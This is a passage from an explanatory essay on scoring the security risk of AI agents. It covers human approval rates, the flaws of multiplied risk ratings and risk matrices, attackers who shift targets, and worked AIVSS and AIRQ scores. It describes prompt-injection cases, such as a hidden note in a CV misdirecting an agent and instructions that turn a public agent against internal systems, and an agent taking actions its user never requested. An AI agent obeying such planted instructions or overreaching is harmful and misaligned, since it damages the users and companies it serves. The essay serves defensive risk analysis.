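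Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. With a plain log of the same facts, the rate of harmful approvals was 32.5%. After adjustment, the best interface's rate was 7.9 points lower than the log's, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. With better review, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and the volunteers refused 14% of legitimate requests instead of 8%. The slower decisions would add nearly an hour a day for someone who checks 200 drafts.

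In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach. In a second group, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, but people still approved 46% of them, so the control was only 54% effective despite perfect detection.

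A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and when it asked, they usually agreed. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Refusal rates also varied widely between actions. Among people who reviewed each action separately, 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport. Some of this overreach was fairly harmless, so approving it wasn't always a mistake.

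The next table applies these rates to the support agent as if approval were its only control:

| Source of the rate | Harmful or unrequested actions stopped | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| *Belief at Risk*, assumed | 80% | $32,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 75.8% | $39,000 |
| Yan, separate approval of every action | 59.6% | $65,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | $88,000 |
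| Anthropic, coding testers | 13.6% | $138,000 |

The rates come from different tasks, so the last column only shows how much the choice matters. The studies differ partly because reviewers in one met harmful actions more often. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were harmful, which keeps people alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to ordinary work. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its classifier beats human review.

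Reviewers also do badly when they have to notice a problem on their own. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV led the agent to recommend the wrong candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. An approval screen that relies on the agent's own description of its actions has this weakness, so Hossain and colleagues take their evidence from a separate record of what the agent did.

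Human approval also loses coverage when people switch it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approval. If reviewers see only three quarters of dangerous commands and stop 13.6% of those, the control's effectiveness is about 10%.

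An approval log doesn't show how often reviewers catch dangerous requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which could mean that nearly all requests are safe or that nobody is reading them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company can measure its own rate as the tester study did, by occasionally replacing a routine request with one that looks dangerous but does nothing, and counting how many of these its reviewers refuse.

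## When the factors may be multiplied

Multiplying attempts, success rate, controls and mean loss gives the support agent's expected annual loss only if four premises hold:

1. Every factor is on a ratio scale, so that twice the number means twice the quantity.
2. Every factor is conditional on the one before it. The success rate has to describe the kind of attempts this agent receives, and the loss has to describe the attacks that succeed.
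3. The calculation allows for factors that rise and fall together.
4. Attackers behave the same way after the company changes its defences, or the analyst models how they respond.

Flood analysts come close to meeting all four premises. The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes their chain of estimates: how often a river reaches a given flow, how high the water rises at that flow, how likely the levee is to hold at that height, and how much damage a flood of that extent causes. Flooding also doesn't target the weakest defenses, as an attacker might. Even so, according to the review, an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 is not unusual in mature assessments. Agent scores have a weaker basis, and many of them fail to meet even the first premise.

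### Multiplying ranks

Suppose a company rates two risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and multiplies the ratings:

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 (0.05 a year) | 5 ($5 million) | 10 | $250,000 |
| B | 4 (0.5 a year) | 3 ($50,000) | 12 | $25,000 |

B has the higher score, but A's expected loss is ten times as large.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains the error using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, which rules out multiplying ordinal ratings. The number 5 in the table is just a label for the top level of impact. If the company relabels that level as 7, the impacts stay the same, but A's score rises to 14 and overtakes B's.

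Adding ranks can work if each step multiplies the quantity by a constant factor. In the example, two steps of likelihood multiply the frequency by 10, and two steps of impact multiply the damage by 100. If the steps are even, half the likelihood rank plus the impact rank gives 6 for A and 5 for B, and a difference of 1 means a factor of 10 in the product of frequency and damage. The 1979 worksheet from the National Bureau of Standards is sound because its step numbers are exponents.

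Another safe option is to use the product only to look up a risk category. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), which compares four protocols that agents use to communicate, rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. Products of 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 6 and 9 as high. The paper attaches no other meaning to the number. The scores in MATRA's 1-to-9 matrix should be treated the same way.

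*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that scores hazards from 1 to 64 as frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability). The review found it unclear how the developer sets each rating.

Making detectability a separate factor is also questionable. Krisper criticises failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, for doing this, because a hazard does not become less severe when someone can detect it. For an agent, detection should be part of the estimate of loss per event, like the alarm for mass lookups.

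Decimals can make ratings look like measurements. The National Research Council describes a vulnerability index that averages experts' weighted ratings of fences, gates and similar protections. In an example with invented data for downtown Chicago, improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, and the presenters claimed a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The Council's committee could not tell whether this meant 31% less money lost, 31% fewer casualties or something else. It added that if the two values were accurate only to within 20%, the higher one could actually be the lower.

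### Cox's results on risk matrices

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined risk matrices, which turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority level. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. Two users may rate the same risk in opposite ways, and the categories are no basis for dividing a budget between countermeasures.

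Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, about fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the one-ounce leak would have negligible severity. It therefore comes out as a medium risk and the ten-pound leak as a high one. Over a week, though, the small leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

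A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one, partly because its cells have straight sides. On a chart of probability against impact, risks of equal size lie on a curve, because doubling one value and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. These curves cut across the cells. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1 and the matrix splits each at 0.5. A risk whose probability and impact are both 0.51 lands in the top cell, with a product of 0.26. A risk with a probability of 0.99 and an impact of 0.49 lands in a lower cell, although its product is 0.49.

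Cox also worked out what a consistent matrix would look like. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, sets out his three requirements:

- Every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- No small increase in both probability and impact moves a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
- Risks of equal size get the same colour, at least in the top and bottom categories.

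Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets these requirements. The lowest row and column are green, the cell at the highest level of both axes is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

The table in the agent-protocol paper doesn't follow this pattern. It has three high cells instead of one, and it rates a low-likelihood, high-impact risk as medium, where Cox's colouring would make it green. But Cox's proof relies on the lowest level reaching down to zero. If "low likelihood" means between once in ten years and once in a hundred years, an event that could bankrupt the company still has a large expected loss, so green would be the wrong colour.

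Matrices in use often have worse faults. According to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, most of the papers in one review used inconsistent colours, and some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. The way people assign ratings makes it even harder to tell risks apart. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites Douglas Hubbard's finding that 75% of responses on five-point scales are a 3 or a 4. If that holds independently for likelihood and impact, 56% of all risks will score 9, 12 or 16.

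Matrices do worst when frequency falls as severity rises. Cox says they can then be "worse than useless", because a random choice would do better. Suppose, with the matrix split at 0.5 again, that every risk's probability and impact add up to 0.75. A risk with values of 0.7 and 0.05 gets one high rating, so it ranks above a risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35, which gets two low ratings. But the first risk's product is only 0.035, while the second's is 0.14. The order is wrong for every pair of risks with different ratings. A company's agents could easily follow this pattern if a public chatbot attracts many attacks but can do little damage, while an internal payment agent attracts few but could lose a large sum.

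Julian Talbot (2018), who writes for risk practitioners, agrees that matrices can mislead people, especially inexperienced or biased ones, but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Talbot also objects that the only table of consequences in Cox's article is poor, so the article does not fairly test a carefully defined matrix. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing harm from AI, cites cyber and operational risk research in which ordinal scales gave reproducible priorities despite scarce data.

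Any team that multiplies the ratings of A and B will make the same mistake, so priorities can be reproducible and still wrong. Multiplication does rank two agents correctly when one rates higher on both likelihood and impact, provided the ratings themselves are right.

### Factors that move together

Using frequencies and dollars instead of ranks fixes the scales but can still give the wrong total. Suppose the support agent has two kinds of year, which are equally likely. In a busy year, an organised gang has found a buyer for customer records, so there are more attempts and each success costs more. With the controls in place, 0.5% of attempts succeed in either kind of year:

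| Kind of year | Attempts | Loss events | Loss per event | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 10 | 0.05 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| Busy | 70 | 0.35 | $350,000 | $122,500 |
| Average of the two | 40 | 0.2 | $200,000 | $62,500 |

The averages for attempts and loss per event are the same as in the original example, and multiplying them gives the familiar $40,000. The true expected loss is $62,500. The difference is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities move together:

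> Mean of (events × loss per event) = mean events × mean loss per event + covariance

Here the covariance is $22,500. If the expensive incidents came in the quiet years instead, the expected loss would be $17,500 in both kinds of year, and the product of the averages would be more than twice that.

The error depends on how the analyst averages the losses. The $200,000 figure gives both kinds of year equal weight, but seven out of eight loss events happen in busy years. The mean loss per event is $312,500, and multiplying this by 0.2 gives the correct $62,500. A company with enough records would get this mean by dividing its total losses by the number of incidents, but a company that asks an expert what an incident costs in a typical year probably wouldn't get it.

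Controls can also affect the size of a loss. The National Research Council notes that better flood protection encourages people to build on the floodplain, which increases the damage when a flood comes. Similarly, a company that installs a good email filter may feel safe enough to give the agent access to payments. If so, the filter makes losses less frequent but larger, and a score that includes only the first effect understates the risk.

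A defender of the simple product could reply that it at least makes its assumptions visible, because it lists attempts and losses separately and a colleague can ask whether they are correlated. The National Research Council also considers the three factors it reviewed a suitable way to break down risk and organise information. The error in this example is a factor of about 1.6, too small to change the order of two agents whose expected losses differ a hundredfold.

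### Attackers who choose their target

After 2001, US officials applied the same kind of product to terrorism, multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) criticises this formula for ignoring correlations between the factors. It also argues that risks calculated this way cannot be added across targets. For instance, if two agents can read the same customer records, adding their risks may count the same theft twice. The paper's more basic objection is that assigning probabilities to the actions of opponents who adapt, without modelling how they pursue their goals, can produce ambiguous or mistaken estimates.

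The National Research Council came to a similar conclusion. Multiplying the factors makes sense for natural hazards, because a storm strikes at random. A terrorist prefers a soft target, so the probability of an attack depends on the vulnerability, and the committee judged the product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It said that conditional probabilities could capture some of this dependence and still be multiplied, but could not capture how a defender's choices affect an attacker's. It recommended writing risk as f(T, V, C), a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, to remind analysts that the three interact.

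For AI agents, this feedback can mean that hardening one of them moves attacks to another. Suppose the company also runs a sales agent. Neither agent has controls yet, and 2% of attempts succeed against either one. A successful attack costs $200,000 on the support agent and $500,000 on the sales agent. The company then adds controls to the support agent that stop 75% of successful attacks:

| Situation | Attempts on support agent | Attempts on sales agent | Total expected annual loss |
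|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 40 | 10 | $260,000 |
| After, nobody moves | 40 | 10 | $140,000 |
| After, 10 attempts move | 30 | 20 | $230,000 |
| After, 30 attempts move | 10 | 40 | $410,000 |

A score calculated with attempts held fixed would show a saving of $120,000. If 14 or more attempts move to the sales agent, the company is worse off than before. Attackers might have left that agent alone before because it was harder to find, or because their gain from an attack differs from the company's loss. If they moved to other companies' agents instead, the company would save more than $120,000, but an insurer covering all those companies might save nothing.

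Past success rates can be misleading too. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two types of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

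Attack B works about twice as often as attack A for either group. A has the higher total only because the elite attackers mostly chose it, so a defender who knows only the totals would protect against A. If new defences push the elite attackers towards B, their success rate will rise. A company could miss the same pattern in its logs if skilled attackers have so far concentrated on one of its agents.

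Brown and Cox also show that a risk estimate can become wrong once attackers learn of it. If experts ranked five possible attacks by likelihood, attackers might avoid the top two because they expect strong defences there, and the bottom two because those seem unlikely to work. Only the middle attack would then happen. A company that published its agents' risk scores could have the same problem.

How far this applies to AI agents depends on the attacker. Instructions planted on a public web page reach whichever agents happen to read it, so it is reasonable to assume a fixed attempt frequency, at least for a while. That assumption is much less reasonable for a criminal who has chosen a specific company and can rehearse on a copy of its agent.

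### Comparison with unaided judgement

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended expected consequences as a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. When Brown and Cox criticised their work, Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answers that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that a small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is correct, but a counterexample doesn't show how often multiplying the factors gives a wrong answer in practice, or whether people would decide better without it.

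There is little direct evidence on whether these methods improve decisions. Cox found little research that rigorously tests whether risk matrices do. The National Research Council called the department's methods untested, except those for natural disasters. Brown and Cox say nobody has shown that the terrorism formula produces better results than random choice.

However, none of this shows that unaided judgement is better. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which by their summary found experts' probabilities slightly less useful than random guesses. That is as much a reason to doubt experts who decide without a formula as those who supply the inputs to one.

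*How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants in total. Matrices were not always better than text for presenting risks. People understood a matrix with nonlinear scales better when its labels were also nonlinear. These results can help a company present its scores, but they don't show whether scoring its agents would reduce its losses.

A good test would also need a suitable baseline. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US system that was meant to predict political crises with 80% accuracy. Simple models based on past values and facts such as population size came close to that target, but models that use only past values miss every new outbreak of conflict. An agent score could similarly look accurate if the same few agents caused trouble every year. The test should therefore compare how well the score identifies newly dangerous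 agents with how well the security team does so without it.

### Alternatives to a single product

A conditional tree multiplies the factors separately for each situation. The table of quiet and busy years is a small tree with two branches. An analyst could split each branch again by the attacker's skill, which would have revealed the danger of attack B. But two kinds of year, two levels of skill and four routes of attack already require 16 success rates, and most companies would have to guess nearly all of them.

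Estimates that use ranges can also account for dependence between factors. Krisper recommends estimating a range for each factor, simulating the losses and plotting the chance of exceeding each amount, which the organisation compares with the risk it is willing to accept. The earlier simulation of the support agent, which gave an average loss of $116,000 a year, treated the inputs as independent. The average rises to about $166,000 if the logarithms of attempts and loss per event have a correlation of 0.5, and falls to about $81,000 if the correlation is −0.5. An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can report all three figures.

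Game models account for attackers who respond to defences. In the two-level models that Cox recommends, the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best outcome. This requires knowing what the attacker wants and what the attacker can find out. When the defender doesn't know this, Brown and Cox suggest listing the attack probabilities consistent with the available facts and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

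In their example, an attacker must choose between two attacks, with a 30% and a 60% chance of success. A simple analysis predicts that the attacker will choose the second, so the defender would spend the whole budget on defending against it. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether the second attack will work, and switches to the first if it won't, defending only against the second saves an expected 540,000 lives, compared with 576,000 if the budget is split.

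The same reasoning applies to the support and sales agents. Suppose that, for the same money, the company could stop 40% of successful attacks on both agents instead of 75% on one:

| Defence | Expected loss if nobody moves | Expected loss if 30 attempts move to the sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on the support agent only | $140,000 | $410,000 |
| 40% on both agents | $156,000 | $264,000 |

Protecting both agents costs the company $16,000 a year if attackers keep the same target and saves it $146,000 if 30 attempts move to the other agent. Attackers also have less reason to move, because attacks on either agent still succeed equally often.

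Decision trees can avoid the arithmetic. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to help organisations decide which software flaws to fix first. In the version used by the US cyber security agency CISA, analysts answer questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Each combination of answers leads to one of four priorities, from keeping track of the flaw to acting on it as soon as possible.

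A company could write a similar decision tree for its agents. The questions might be whether text from outsiders can reach the agent, whether the agent can take irreversible actions, and whether ordinary software limits those actions. If the answers were yes, yes and no, the company would not deploy the agent. Anyone can see which answers led to the decision, and nobody has to multiply ranks. But someone still has to decide which combinations of answers are acceptable, and the tree doesn't produce an expected loss to compare with the price of a control.

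## Two published agent scores, worked through

A company that doesn't want to build its own tree or simulation can use a published score. Two scores with complete formulas appeared in 2026. AIVSS rates a single flaw in an agent, while AIRQ rates a whole agent. A high score is bad in AIVSS but good in AIRQ.

### How AIVSS works

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, develops the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced the latest version on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

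AIVSS starts from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. In CVSS version 4.0, assessors record how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and what access or user action it needs. They also rate how badly the attack would affect the flawed system and any systems connected to it. NIST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator* converts these inputs into a base score. OWASP tells assessors to count everything a hijacked agent can reach through its tools and other agents as a connected system, so the base score includes blast radius.

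AIVSS then adds an uplift for the agent's traits and scales the result for mitigation:

> Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
>
> AIVSS = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum covers ten traits. An assessor rates each one 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Trait | Rated 0 if | Rated 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
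| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools, such as database or cloud access |
| Language | It takes only structured inputs | Ordinary text directly drives its plans and tool use |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same action | Its actions vary widely, with weak guardrails |
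| Opacity | Logs fully explain its actions | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It keeps memories across sessions |
| Identity | It uses one fixed account | It can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It coordinates with other agents in complex ways |
| Self-modification | Its configuration is fixed | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

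The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97. OWASP sets this value close to 1.00 because a prompt injection is ordinary text that anyone can copy, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack.

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial mitigation and 0.67 for strong mitigation. The default is 1.00 because controls on agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass. An assessor can use 0.67 only with evidence that the controls work reliably in real operation.

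In OWASP's tool-misuse case, an attacker types malicious instructions into a public agent, which then uses internal code-generation tools to infect the company's systems. The base score is 9.4. The agent rates 1 on eight traits and 0.5 on persistence and self-modification, so the factor sum is 9:

> Uplift = (10 − 9.4) × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52
>
> AIVSS = (9.4 + 0.52) × 1.00 = 9.9

With strong mitigation, the score would be 9.92 × 0.67 = 6.6. AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so the flaw would drop from critical (9.0 and above) to medium (4.0 to 6.9).

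### What changes an AIVSS score and what doesn't

The formula has no term for how often attacks are attempted. The threat multiplier reflects whether an exploit exists, but not how often anyone uses it. Even the score difference between a theoretical flaw and one under active attack can be tiny. In the tool-misuse case, the score is 9.7 with a multiplier of 0.50 and 9.9 with a multiplier of 1.00.

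The uplift is small there because the base score is already close to 10. An agent with none of the ten traits would still score 9.4. A developer who removed this agent's autonomy, memory and tools would lower the score only from 9.9 to 9.8, unless the changes also lowered the base score.

The reverse happens when the base score is low. Before mitigation, the formula is a weighted average of the base score and 10:

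> Base + uplift = (1 − w) × base + w × 10, where w = (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

For the agent in the tool-misuse case, w is 0.87, so the flaw determines only 13% of the result. A flaw with a base score of 2.1, which is low on the CVSS scale, would score 9.0 in that agent and count as critical.

These are five of OWASP's ten worked cases, all without mitigation:

| Case | CVSS base | Factor sum | Uplift | AIVSS |
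|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.3 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

In the goal-manipulation case, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's aims until it gives inaccurate answers. More than two thirds of the score comes from the assistant's traits. OWASP concludes that the developer should restrict the assistant rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. That advice is sensible, but the formula gives those traits too much weight. A flaw with a base score of 0, meaning it has no impact, would still score 6.3 in the same assistant.

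Across all ten cases, CVSS rates three flaws as critical, three as high, three as medium and one as low. AIVSS rates seven as critical and three as high, so its bands separate them less. OWASP says the uplift can significantly reorder flaws, but in its own cases the only change is that cascading failures moves ahead of identity impersonation.

Mitigation can lower a score by at most 33%, because the lowest mitigation factor is 0.67. A control that stops 80% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% can both count as strong and get the same factor. OWASP argues that no control can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. That is a good reason to keep the score above zero, but it doesn't explain why the lowest factor should be 0.67 instead of, say, 0.2. OWASP describes the figure as provisional. Its contributors chose it by consensus and plan to adjust it when organisations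 report how well their mitigations work.

The same limit can also make a flaw look too safe. Since 10 × 0.67 is 6.7, a flaw with strong mitigation can never rank above medium, even if the attacks that still get through could bankrupt the company.

Some controls can count twice. Requiring a person to approve every action reduces the autonomy rating to 0, and an assessor could also credit the approval step as mitigation. Strict guardrails similarly reduce the non-determinism rating. The document gives no rule for separating a control's effect on these ratings from its credit as mitigation.

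OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across flaws, because the scores are ordinal. It also advises treating scores in the same band as equivalent, so 9.4 and 9.7 should get the same priority. Both points are correct, but AIVSS also averages ordinal ratings when it divides the factor sum by ten. This gives a half-step in the language factor the same weight as a half-step in the tools factor, although access to a database probably matters more than taking instructions in plain text.

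Relying on bands also means that a small difference in judgement can move a score near a boundary into another band. The memory-manipulation case scores 8.9, just below critical. If another assessor rated any one trait half a step higher, it would score 9.1 and become critical. OWASP is also working on a decision-tree method, based on SSVC, to help organisations turn the bands into decisions.

### How AIRQ works

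AIRQ, the AI Risk Quadrant, rates agents as their vendors ship them. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, applied it to 100 agents. All three are affiliated with Adversa AI, a security vendor. The formula is:

> AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

A is the attack surface, meaning how easily someone could compromise the agent, scored from 1 to 10. B is the blast radius, also from 1 to 10. D is the strength of the defences, from 0 to 15.

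For the attack surface, a rater scores ten factors, such as external data and tool execution, from 0 (the agent doesn't have the feature) to 4 (trivial to exploit). The rater then adds a penalty for published evidence of attacks on that agent: 0.5 for a described attack, 1 for a laboratory demonstration, 1.5 for a moderate published vulnerability, and 2 for a severe one or a real incident. No factor can exceed 5. A is twice the weighted average of the factors. An agent with all three parts of the lethal trifecta gets at least 4.8.

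The blast radius is a weighted average of six factors: code execution, files, network access, credentials, autonomous actions and deployment. Each factor is rated from 0 to 4, and the average is scaled to 10. For code execution, an agent gets 0 if it can't run code, 2 if it has a command line limited to its working folder, and 4 if it has administrator rights.

The defence score is the sum of five ratings, each from 0 to 3, for input filtering, isolation, limits on actions, output filtering and monitoring. An agent gets 0 for isolation if it runs with all of its user's privileges, and 3 if the operating system confines it to certain files and either blocks network access by default or allows only listed addresses.

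Defence ratings also depend on the evidence for each control. A control can get a 3 only if outsiders can verify it, for example through published tests or open-source code. Technical documentation from the vendor is enough for a 2, and an inference from the agent's design is enough for a 1. A control gets at most a 1 if the vendor only claims to have "advanced input filtering". If users can switch off approval in one step, the rating for limits on actions can't exceed 1, however detailed the permission system is.

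Adversa AI says an automated pipeline produces the ratings. AI systems collect public evidence about each agent, turn it into a profile and calculate the scores. Two AI reviews, one from an architect's perspective and one from an analyst's, then check the scores against the evidence. People review any flagged results and approve the final set. The company says repeated runs on the same evidence from the same period give "extremely close" base scores.

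AIRQ scores agents without testing them. The project's website, Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, says AIRQ is neither a penetration test nor a certification.

### A high AIRQ score means capability matched by defence

An AIRQ score is intended to show how much "AI risk appetite" an agent supports, meaning how much capability a company can reasonably adopt given the agent's defences. Companies are meant to compare the score with the risk they are willing to take. Blast radius raises the score because it also represents what the agent can do.

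The effect of the attack surface depends on the defences. At D = 7, the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the score is simply B. Below 7, a larger attack surface lowers the score. Above 7, it raises the score. Four invented agents show the results:

| Agent | A | B | D | AIRQ score | Published label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly harmless, best possible defences | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1.19 | Critical risk |
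| Maximum exposure and damage, no defences | 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | High risk |
| Capable, well defended | 4.8 | 6 | 10 | 7.26 | Minimal risk |
| The same agent with more ways in | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7.58 | Minimal risk |

The nearly harmless agent gets the worst label, while an agent with no defences and the largest possible blast radius gets a better one. This fits the score's stated purpose, since an agent that can do almost nothing supports very little ambition. Adversa AI acknowledges that the formula penalises low capability even in a well-defended agent, but that makes "critical risk" the wrong name for a low score. The company calls the labels a recommended reading aid, but a buyer who takes them literally could reject the safest agent on the list.

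AIRQ also places each agent in one of four quadrants based on A and D alone:

| | Defences below 7 | Defences 7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Attack surface 5 or above | Exposed Giants | Fortified Leaders |
| Attack surface below 5 | Humble Providers | Tight Operators |

The nearly harmless agent is a Tight Operator, a group that Neelou and colleagues call the lowest-risk profile in the landscape, so its quadrant contradicts the label on its score. To judge how dangerous an agent is, it is better to look at A, B and D separately.

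When D is above 7, the evidence penalty raises an agent's score and makes it look better, unless the rater also lowers a defence rating in response to the evidence. Suppose an agent has A = 5, B = 6 and D = 10, which gives a score of 7.29. Researchers then publish a severe vulnerability in the way it runs tools. The penalty of 2 on that factor, which has a weight of 15%, raises A to 5.6 and the score to 7.36.

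Adversa AI derives the constants 7 and 5 from its own rubrics. A defence score of 7 is an average of 1.4 out of 3 per factor, and 5 is just above the trifecta floor of 4.8, which was rescaled from 6.0 in an earlier edition. The company acknowledges that the weights reflect an editorial judgement about which factors matter most, and none of these numbers comes from data on losses.

### What AIRQ found in 100 agents

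Of the 100 agents, 40 were Exposed Giants, 33 were Tight Operators, 16 were Humble Providers and 11 were Fortified Leaders. Ninety-eight had the lethal trifecta. Coding agents and agents that control a whole computer had the largest attack surfaces and blast radiuses, and the weakest defences. About half of the Fortified Leaders came from established business platforms that already had access controls and audit systems before the vendors added AI.

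The 11% depends partly on the cut-offs. Neelou and colleagues report that several well-controlled infrastructure tools missed the top quadrant only because the trifecta floor left them at 4.8, below the threshold of 5. They also chose the agents to cover ten product classes, so the percentages don't describe all agents on the market and aren't weighted by how many companies use each one.

The ratings apply to default settings. The report says customers' choices can move a platform's score by several points and recommends scoring both the shipped version and the configured one. A company that has added its own sandbox can't use the published score unadjusted.

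Only 17% of the defence points that AIRQ awarded have backing such as published research, inspectable code or compliance documents. According to the report, the other 83% of claimed defences rest on no public evidence, but AIRQ uses only public sources, so the remaining points must come from vendors' public documentation or from inference. It would be more accurate to call these defences "not independently verified", which doesn't mean that they fail.

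The report finds that tool execution, one of its attack-surface factors, alone explains 76% of the variance in blast radius. However, code execution is also one of the six inputs to blast radius, with a weight of 20%. The tool execution factor also covers file access and exposed credentials, which each have a weight of 15% in blast radius. Adversa AI says that tool execution measures how easily an attacker can reach a capability, while blast radius measures how much damage that capability allows. Even so, a rater who finds an unrestricted command line will probably rate both high.

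By a rough calculation, this overlap could account for much of the 76%. If all six inputs were unrelated and varied equally, code execution, file access and credentials would together account for half of the variance in blast radius. Real products also tend to bundle these permissions, which would raise the share. The finding may still help a buyer decide what to ask first, but it describes how AIRQ's ratings relate to each other and is not evidence of what agents with tools cause.

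The same caution applies to the claim that sandboxing reduces residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and cloud or container isolation by about 6. These ratios compare scores rather than incident counts from isolated and unisolated agents, and isolation is an input to the defence score.

### The support agent on both scores

The original support agent can read and change 500,000 customer records, email any address and request refunds from another agent.

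For AIVSS, the flaw is that the agent follows instructions in customers' emails. An attacker needs no account, and nobody has to click on anything. Assume also that the database login allows deletion, so the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability is high. If the agent and its database count as one system and other systems are unaffected, the base score is 9.3, the same as in OWASP's supply-chain case. The other inputs are:

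| Input | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, tools, language, non-determinism | 1 each | It acts alone on live data, and emails drive its actions |
| Context, opacity, persistence, multi-agent | 0.5 each | Narrow signals, partial logs, memory within a session, one other agent |
| Identity, self-modification | 0 each | Fixed account and configuration |
| Factor sum | 6 | |
| Threat multiplier | 0.97 | Default |
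| Mitigation factor | 0.83 | Nobody has validated the controls in operation |

The result is (9.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.97) × 0.83, or 8.1, which is high. If the company could show that its controls were strong, the score would be 6.5, which is medium.

AIRQ needs 21 ratings. The company built this agent itself and no one has published research on it, so there are no evidence penalties:

| Attack-surface factor | Weight | Rating |
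|---|---|---|
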